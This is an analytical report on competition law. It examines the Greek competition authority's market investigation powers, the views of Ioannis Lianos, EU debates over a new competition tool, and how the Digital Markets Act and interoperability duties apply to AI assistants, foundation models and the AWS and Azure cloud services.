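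The investigation therefore left the common ownership in place and tried to limit its effects. Information barriers can stop a director from passing on a rival's bid, but they don't remove the investor's financial interest in softer competition. Investors who own both companies can see without any secret information that a price war would cost them money.

### The European tool that shrank

In June 2020 the European Commission consulted on a "new competition tool" that would have given it a power much like the one in Article 11. The Commission could already hold sector inquiries, but these end in a report, as they do under Article 40. The new tool would have let it impose remedies for structural problems without finding an infringement or imposing fines, and in some versions those remedies included break-ups. Its typical targets would have been concentrated markets in which firms avoid competing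 without any agreement, and markets about to tip towards a single winner. The Commission considered limiting the tool to dominant firms or to digital markets, but its broadest option covered any sector.

The Commission dropped that option in December 2020 and instead included a narrower form of market investigation in its proposal for the DMA. It can use these investigations to designate gatekeepers, deal with systematic non-compliance, and consider new services and practices, but not to examine newspaper distributors or builders. Mario Draghi revived the call for a new competition tool in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. By then, Germany had given its own authority the power to impose remedies after a sector inquiry.

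Lianos's recent position on market investigations is clearest on the part of the power that survived, the investigations that keep the DMA's lists up to date. He and his co-authors support these in their 2026 paper, but that doesn't commit him to a general power over every sector. His record at the Greek competition authority suggests he would be comfortable with one, since he presided over the first use of Article 11 in its current form. The authority's 2025 note defends Article 11 as an exceptional tool between antitrust and ex ante regulation, but he had left by then, so the note can't be counted as his own statement.

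### Who should do what

In a 2021 note to the OECD, the Hellenic Competition Commission argued that its own powers blur the line between antitrust and regulation. The note cites several of Lianos's academic works and is the fullest account of how the Commission under him saw the division of labour between the two.

In the ferry market, for example, the competition authority came close to acting as a fare regulator. When Attica Group bought its competitor Hellenic Seaways in 2018, the authority approved the merger on condition that Attica did not raise fares or change the frequency of its services on certain routes. Attica also had to add a weekly call at three remote islands. The authority appointed a trustee to monitor compliance and in 2021 extended most of the conditions for another three years.

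A government can leave a problem to the competition authority, give it to a specialist regulator, or let both act. If both act, they can combine their expertise, but they may reach conflicting decisions. British sector regulators can apply competition law themselves, which reduces this risk, but in Greece only the telecoms and post regulator can do so.

In 2021 the authority proposed a network linking it with four sector regulators, to be established by revising Article 24 of the Competition Act. The members would exchange information on cases, set up joint expert groups to write guidelines, and cooperate on inquiries and inspections. The authority had already signed cooperation agreements with the energy and ports regulators. The plan was modest because each body would keep its own powers. It might have prevented duplicated work, but it would not have settled disputes over who had the right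 to decide, such as the one about telecoms that surrounded Article 2A.

Lianos and his co-authors take a more theoretical approach to the choice, using comparative institutional analysis. The method, which owes much to the American law professor Neil Komesar, starts from the premise that every institution is imperfect. Showing that a market has failed is therefore not enough to justify intervention, because a court or regulator may do worse. Lianos and his co-authors extend the comparison to private rules, and want each society to choose in light of its own public values.

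The authority had made such a practical comparison in December 2019, when it advised the government on newspaper distribution. It considered a publishers' cooperative, a public-private partnership, a special regulator, subsidies, a code of conduct, and an auction in which companies would compete to run the service at the lowest tariff. The eventual decision left Argos in charge of distribution but added an ombudsman, which is roughly the mix of private and public governance that Lianos favours.

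This method is in some tension with the authority's own account of how governments choose. It told the OECD that the balance between competition law and regulation depends on "the dominant perception of the moment" about whether markets or governments are more likely to fail. That is probably historically accurate, but if governments follow the prevailing view, a careful comparison of institutions may have little influence on their choice.

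### Supervision by software

Regulators that have to watch firms continuously can use supervisory technology, which is software that collects and analyses market data for them. Lianos and his co-authors pair it with "regulation by design", in which engineers build a legal duty into a system so that compliance happens automatically. They present both as a public counterpart to the "uncontract", Shoshana Zuboff's term for private arrangements that software enforces without negotiation or trust. They reason that if an orchestrator governs through code, public authorities should be able to do so too.

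Lianos had put part of this into practice at the Hellenic Competition Commission. In its December 2023 newsletter, his last as president, he reported that the authority's data platform checked the prices of more than 60,000 products every day. The technical staff had grown from 3 to 14 since 2019, including five data scientists. The authority was also finishing an automatic alert for prices that stay suspiciously close together for some time.

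Such an alert can direct investigators to a possible cartel, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Two supermarkets may charge the same for milk because they watch each other's prices, which is legal. According to the newsletter, a case also needs evidence such as communication between the firms. Prices are easier to monitor than the power Lianos worries about most. A programme can record that two shops charge €1.50, but it would need access to a platform's internal data to determine whether a ranking unfairly disadvantages a hotel.

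### Discretion without an infringement

A firm in an antitrust case can defend itself by showing that it did nothing wrong. Under Article 11 that defence is largely irrelevant, so much depends on what the authority means by "effective competition". In the newspaper case the term included media diversity, a worthy aim, but one for which economists and judges have no agreed standard. Because the procedure is regulatory, the law does not provide for a hearing of the firms concerned, and public consultation takes its place.

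The courts offer limited protection. Under the case law cited in the authority's decision, judges reviewing proportionality ask only whether a measure is manifestly unsuitable or manifestly goes further than necessary. The requirement that ordinary competition law be inadequate ought to be a firmer limit, but the newspaper decision's section on it fits on one page, although an earlier passage also discusses the point. A separate antitrust investigation of the same market, covered in the Hellenic Competition Commission's *Decision on the ex officio investigation into the press distribution market*, ended in a fine of just over €750,000. The ordinary rules could therefore punish conduct in that market, but they could not easily change who owned the distributor.

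Lianos's defenders could answer that the authority used its discretion mildly. It held two consultations in each case, fined nobody for past conduct and did not order anyone to sell shares. It also said that it needs more evidence for more severe measures. That principle is sensible, and it helps to explain why the authority imposed only notification duties and information barriers when its survey data were thin. On this record, I think overreach was a smaller danger than great effort for little effect. The 2025 note to the OECD describes the measures in both sectors but gives no figures on what they achieved.

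The two-year review is supposed to answer that question, but the timing went badly wrong in both cases. The newspaper ombudsman started work only in the second half of 2023, a few months before the review was due in February 2024. In construction, the deadline for opening a review was January 2025, but the decision did not appear in the Government Gazette until that April.

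## Artificial intelligence and foundation models

Lianos's main work on AI concerns interoperability between different firms' systems. He wrote *‘Scaling Laws’ and Interoperability as the Backbone of the Digital Economy* (2025) with Nicholas Economides, an economist at New York University who specialises in network effects, and Christos Makridis of Arizona State University. The paper examines when the law should require operating systems, cloud platforms, payment systems and AI to be interoperable. This report's account of its argument is based on the published abstract.

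Foundation models are large AI models that companies train on broad data and adapt to many uses. A brief search found no direct statement by Lianos on them or on whether the DMA should list them. His 2026 paper with Eller and Kleinschmitt comes closest, remarking that the Commission could use its power to update the DMA's lists to cover new AI services. Anything more specific about his position is an inference from his wider work.

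### Which gains a platform has to share

Economides and colleagues start from the claim that large digital infrastructures have "superlinear" returns to scale, so doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. These returns combine with feedback between groups of users to produce dominant positions and lasting bottlenecks. For example, a company whose AI assistant has more users sees more of the questions on which the assistant fails, and can use them to improve it. The better assistant attracts more users and developers, whose payments help fund a larger model.

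The three describe an ecosystem as a "lattice" of complementarities that links users, developers, data and infrastructure. In mathematics, a lattice is an ordered set in which any two elements have a smallest element above both and a largest element below both. If x and y are two combinations of data and computing power, x ∨ y takes the larger amount of each input and x ∧ y takes the smaller. The value V is supermodular when

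V(x ∨ y) + V(x ∧ y) ≥ V(x) + V(y).

This generalizes the condition that Lianos and his co-authors use for apps and phones, in which having more of one raises the return on adding more of the other. Economides and colleagues regard scaling laws as the way such relationships show up in data.

For language models, that claim needs an extra step. A well-known formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 estimates a model's prediction error as

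L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the other terms are constants fitted to experiments. The formula has diminishing returns. The researchers put α at about 0.34, so doubling the size of a model removes only about a fifth of the error in the A/N^α term. It also has no interaction between N and D, which means that extra text doesn't make an extra parameter any better at reducing error.

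The complementarity must therefore come from how much customers value lower error. A company may get little from an AI agent that completes 90% of its tasks correctly, because someone has to check everything, and a great deal from one that completes 99% correctly. If value rises at an increasing rate as error falls, data and model size do increase each other's value. That is plausible for many uses of AI, but it depends on the customers, so an authority would have to check it for each use.

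Economides and colleagues want interoperability to weaken the complementarities that entrench a platform's power while preserving those that support quality, safety and innovation. In practice, the law would determine which gains from these complementarities a platform keeps and which its rivals and customers share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phone maker's own assistant is worth 10 to a user and a rival's is worth 13. A close connection to the phone's calendar, screen and microphone adds 6 to an assistant's value, but only the phone maker's assistant has it. The user therefore picks the phone maker's assistant, which is now worth 16, even though the rival's is better without the connection. If the law gives both assistants the same connection, the rival's is worth 19 and the user switches.

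However, a connection that suits every company may be more basic than one built for a single product. If it adds only s to each assistant, the user gets 13 + s from the rival, which is more than the old 16 only if s is greater than 3. If s were 2, the rule would help the rival but leave the user with 15 instead of 16.

Economides and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loss, which they call diluting beneficial complementarities, and that interoperability can create security and privacy risks. For example, an AI assistant that can read a phone's screen can also read its owner's bank messages. Interoperability can also weaken the incentive to invest, since a phone maker that must share a new connection on the day it launches has less reason to build one. This last harm is the hardest for a regulator to measure because it consists partly of features that never appear.

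### Two directions of interoperability

A duty to interoperate can be horizontal or vertical. In *Interoperability in the presence of network effects*, his slides for a Stanford talk, Economides (2024) calls interoperability horizontal when products at the same level of the digital value chain work together and vertical when the products are at different levels. In AI, a horizontal duty could require two companies to let their chatbots exchange a user's saved conversations and preferences. A vertical duty could require a phone maker to let a rival's assistant use the same operating system functions as its own assistant.

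ICLE's *Network Effects and Interoperability* describes both horizontal and vertical interoperability duties in the DMA. The horizontal duty applies to messaging services. The vertical duties cover rival app stores, apps installed from outside a store, and access to important functions of operating systems and devices.

Vertical interoperability probably matters more for AI at present than horizontal interoperability, though this is an inference, not a finding of Economides and colleagues. People stay on a messaging service because their friends use it, and a horizontal duty removes that reason. But a chatbot user gains little when friends use the same chatbot. Moving saved conversations would make switching easier, but would not give a new assistant access to the user's calendar.

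Economides and colleagues compare several ways the law has imposed interoperability, from telephone networks and the Microsoft antitrust cases to digital health and the DMA. The European Microsoft case shows why antitrust and regulation differ little in this area. In 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to give competitors the information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. In 2008 it fined the company another €899 million for having charged too much for that information. Enforcing the antitrust decision had meant years of supervising technical documents and their price, which is much of what a regulator does under an ex ante law.

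The three also argue that interoperability has become a broader legal principle in the EU, in both competition law and digital regulation. The Android Auto judgment, which eased access to platforms designed to be open, supports their argument. If they are right, a court might grant an AI company access to a system that no legislation lists. But each of these laws has its own conditions, and a company that doesn't qualify under any of them can't simply rely on the principle.

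### AI inside services the DMA already covers

The DMA lists ten core platform services, and foundation models are not among them. The law took effect in November 2022, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Regulating artificial intelligence*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that represents claimants against Google and Apple, traces the Commission's first response to two documents: a May 2024 statement by the High-Level Group that advises it on the DMA, and a September 2024 Commission policy brief on generative AI.

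Under the basic approach, the DMA applies to AI that a gatekeeper builds into a designated service. If Google puts AI-written answers at the top of its search results, the rules on search still apply to the page. Lianos sat on the High-Level Group that year, but a joint statement is poor evidence of his own view.

The Commission used this approach in January 2026, when it opened proceedings to specify how Google must open Android to AI services that compete with Gemini, Google's own AI. The DMA already obliges Google to let other companies use the Android functions that its own services use. A second set of proceedings concerned the search data that Google must share with competing search engines, including whether AI chatbot providers qualify to receive it.

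The Android proceedings are close to the invented example above. The duty is vertical, the phone's operating system is the bottleneck, and the Commission has to decide how good the rival's connection must be. The Commission could act without putting foundation models on the list or showing that Google dominates a market for AI, but it needed a separate procedure to turn a general duty into technical instructions. This gives some support to Akman's fear that applying the DMA's duties would require detailed investigation after all.

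"Virtual assistants" are also on the list. The DMA defines them as software that handles requests by giving access to other services or controlling connected devices. An AI agent that books a table or orders a taxi fits that definition fairly well, and better than a chatbot that only answers questions. The Commission could therefore bring some popular AI products under the DMA without changing the law. A company that sells software developers access to its model is harder to fit into any of the ten entries.

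That gap came up in the DMA's first review, for which the Commission held a consultation on AI. In *Our submission to the European Commission’s consultation on AI* (2025), the think tank Open Future accepts that the law can deal with AI inside an existing core platform service, but asks the Commission to make foundation models a core platform service in their own right and to act on bottlenecks in data. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023) had already made a similar proposal for generative AI. It recommends listing certain AI software, treating some developers as gatekeepers, and checking whether the existing duties would suit them.

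### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

AI companies need a lot of computing power, and many rent it from cloud providers. The DMA lists cloud computing among the services it can regulate, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft's Azure do not meet its numerical thresholds. The threshold of 45 million monthly end users suits social networks better than services that sell computing to businesses.

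The Commission can also designate a company on qualitative grounds after a market investigation. It opened three investigations into cloud computing on 18 November 2025. According to the Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), two concern whether AWS and Azure are important gateways between businesses and consumers even though they miss the thresholds. The third examines whether the DMA can deal effectively with practices in this sector, since its duties were written largely for consumer platforms.

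On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it was inclined to designate them as gatekeepers. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) identifies AWS and Azure as the EU's largest and second-largest cloud services. ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks deterring European investment and innovation* reports that the Commission also found that their capacity and investments seem to have far outpaced those of their competitors.

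Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reports that the Commission pointed to the companies' large, long-standing customer bases, which find switching costly, and to the way both companies keep much of the new demand for AI computing inside their own ecosystems. For example, a bank that already stores its records with Azure has an obvious reason to run its AI there too. The Commission's reasoning is very close to Lianos's argument that a firm that controls one bottleneck can extend its influence into neighbouring markets, although there is no evidence that the Commission took the idea from him.

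The final decisions have taken longer than the Commission planned. Stan, relying on a Bloomberg report, wrote in October that the Commission meant to adopt them in November, though the date could slip. On 30 November, Dobler (2026), in *EU-Kommission will AWS und Azure als Gatekeeper zusätzliche Pflichten auferlegen*, still wrote only that the Commission wanted to impose the new duties. Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote on 6 December that two unnamed sources expected the designations but the Commission had not confirmed them.

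Once designated, the companies would have six months to comply. They could not favour their own products, and would have to work with rival services and let customers move their data. These rules could matter to an AI company when a cloud provider offers its own models alongside competitors' models in one catalogue. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches.

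AWS replied in June that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act, and that further rules could deter investment in Europe. The first point has some merit, because the Data Act forbids cloud providers to charge customers for switching from 12 January 2027. But a company that switches may still have to pay to rewrite software that it built around one provider's tools. AWS has an obvious interest in the second point, but deterred investment is also one of the drawbacks that Economides and colleagues accept in principle. Neither their abstract nor AWS's reply estimates how much investment could be lost.

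The cloud cases also weaken the usual claim that ex ante rules are fast. When a company passes the numerical thresholds, designation takes weeks. Here the Commission had to study the sector for more than a year, and even a designation in December 2026 would not bind the companies until June 2027, 19 months after the investigations began. That is still well below the five-year average for abuse cases that Akman cites, but a test based on customers' dependence, the kind Lianos prefers, takes time to apply under any law.

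### The dispute over new rules for AI

Supporters of ex ante rules for AI disagree about where the main risk to competition lies. Most of the policy debate has concerned chips, data and cloud computing, but *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* looks mainly at the products that reach consumers. According to the paper, markets for these products are the most likely to tip and lock consumers in, especially on mobile phones, where companies are building models into operating systems and developing agents that act for the user. The paper recommends ex ante rules based on the DMA's existing principles, as a complement to competition law.

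This is a good argument for the Android proceedings but a weaker one for adding foundation models to the list. If the bottleneck is the phone, the Commission can already regulate it. Open Future's proposal is justified only if the models themselves are, or will soon become, bottlenecks. That could happen if the cost of training a leading model left only one or two suppliers. For now, several companies sell such models, and others publish models that anyone can download and run.

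The case for relying on antitrust is largely about timing. In a white paper, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) grants that competition law may be slow but values its open-ended standards, which can adapt as markets change. A specialised regime acts sooner and more precisely, but new technology can make it obsolete, and ICLE thinks the DMA already risks ageing quickly. ChatGPT's arrival in the same month as the DMA is good evidence for this argument. Google has been among ICLE's funders, which is a reason for caution but does not make the argument wrong.

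Akman points out that many of the DMA's duties came out of antitrust cases. Few AI cases have been completed, which suggests a related reason to wait. Lawmakers writing new duties now would have to guess which practices will prove harmful, and a mistaken duty would bind every designated company until the law changed.

Antitrust can also move faster than its reputation suggests. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's WhatsApp terms, which kept rival AI chatbots off the service. That same month, the Italian competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while its own case continued. Such interim measures can stop a practice before the final decision, but the authority needs a strong initial case and must show that the company is dominant. They are therefore much less useful against a firm such as a mid-sized model supplier, even if its customers can't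 easily leave.

CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include large technology companies as well as regulators, takes a more selective approach. Under the framework in its *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026), interoperability may be justified if the operator of an important and durable bottleneck also competes in related markets or benefits from strong network effects. The operator must also have market power, face too little competition, and lack an objective reason to deny others fair access. Policymakers then decide where to impose openness. Economides and colleagues likewise want the duty to apply where the complementarities are, and warn about fragmentation, which in AI might mean many incompatible technical standards.

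Android meets this test well because Google runs the operating system and also offers an assistant, and few users will change phones to get a different assistant. A foundation model meets it less well as long as customers can choose among several. But CERRE requires market power, and Lianos would probably consider that requirement too narrow.

Suppose a small software company has built a legal research product on one supplier's model and spent a year adjusting its instructions and tests to that model. Questions from the lawyers who use the product pass through the supplier's servers. The supplier can change the price or withdraw the model, and depending on the contract, it may learn enough from the traffic to launch a competing legal product. Applying Lianos's ideas to this example is an inference, but he might call the supplier's control over the model bottleneck power and its view of the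 traffic panopticon power. The supplier may be neither dominant nor a gatekeeper, in which case antitrust and the DMA would give the company little protection.

Article 2A, the Greek clause, was meant for this kind of dependence, but it probably would not have helped here either. A company choosing a model today can find at least four suppliers, which might have been enough for the clause's exemption to apply. As with hotels and booking sites, the authority would have had to decide whether those alternatives were still viable, in this case for a company that had spent a year working with one model.
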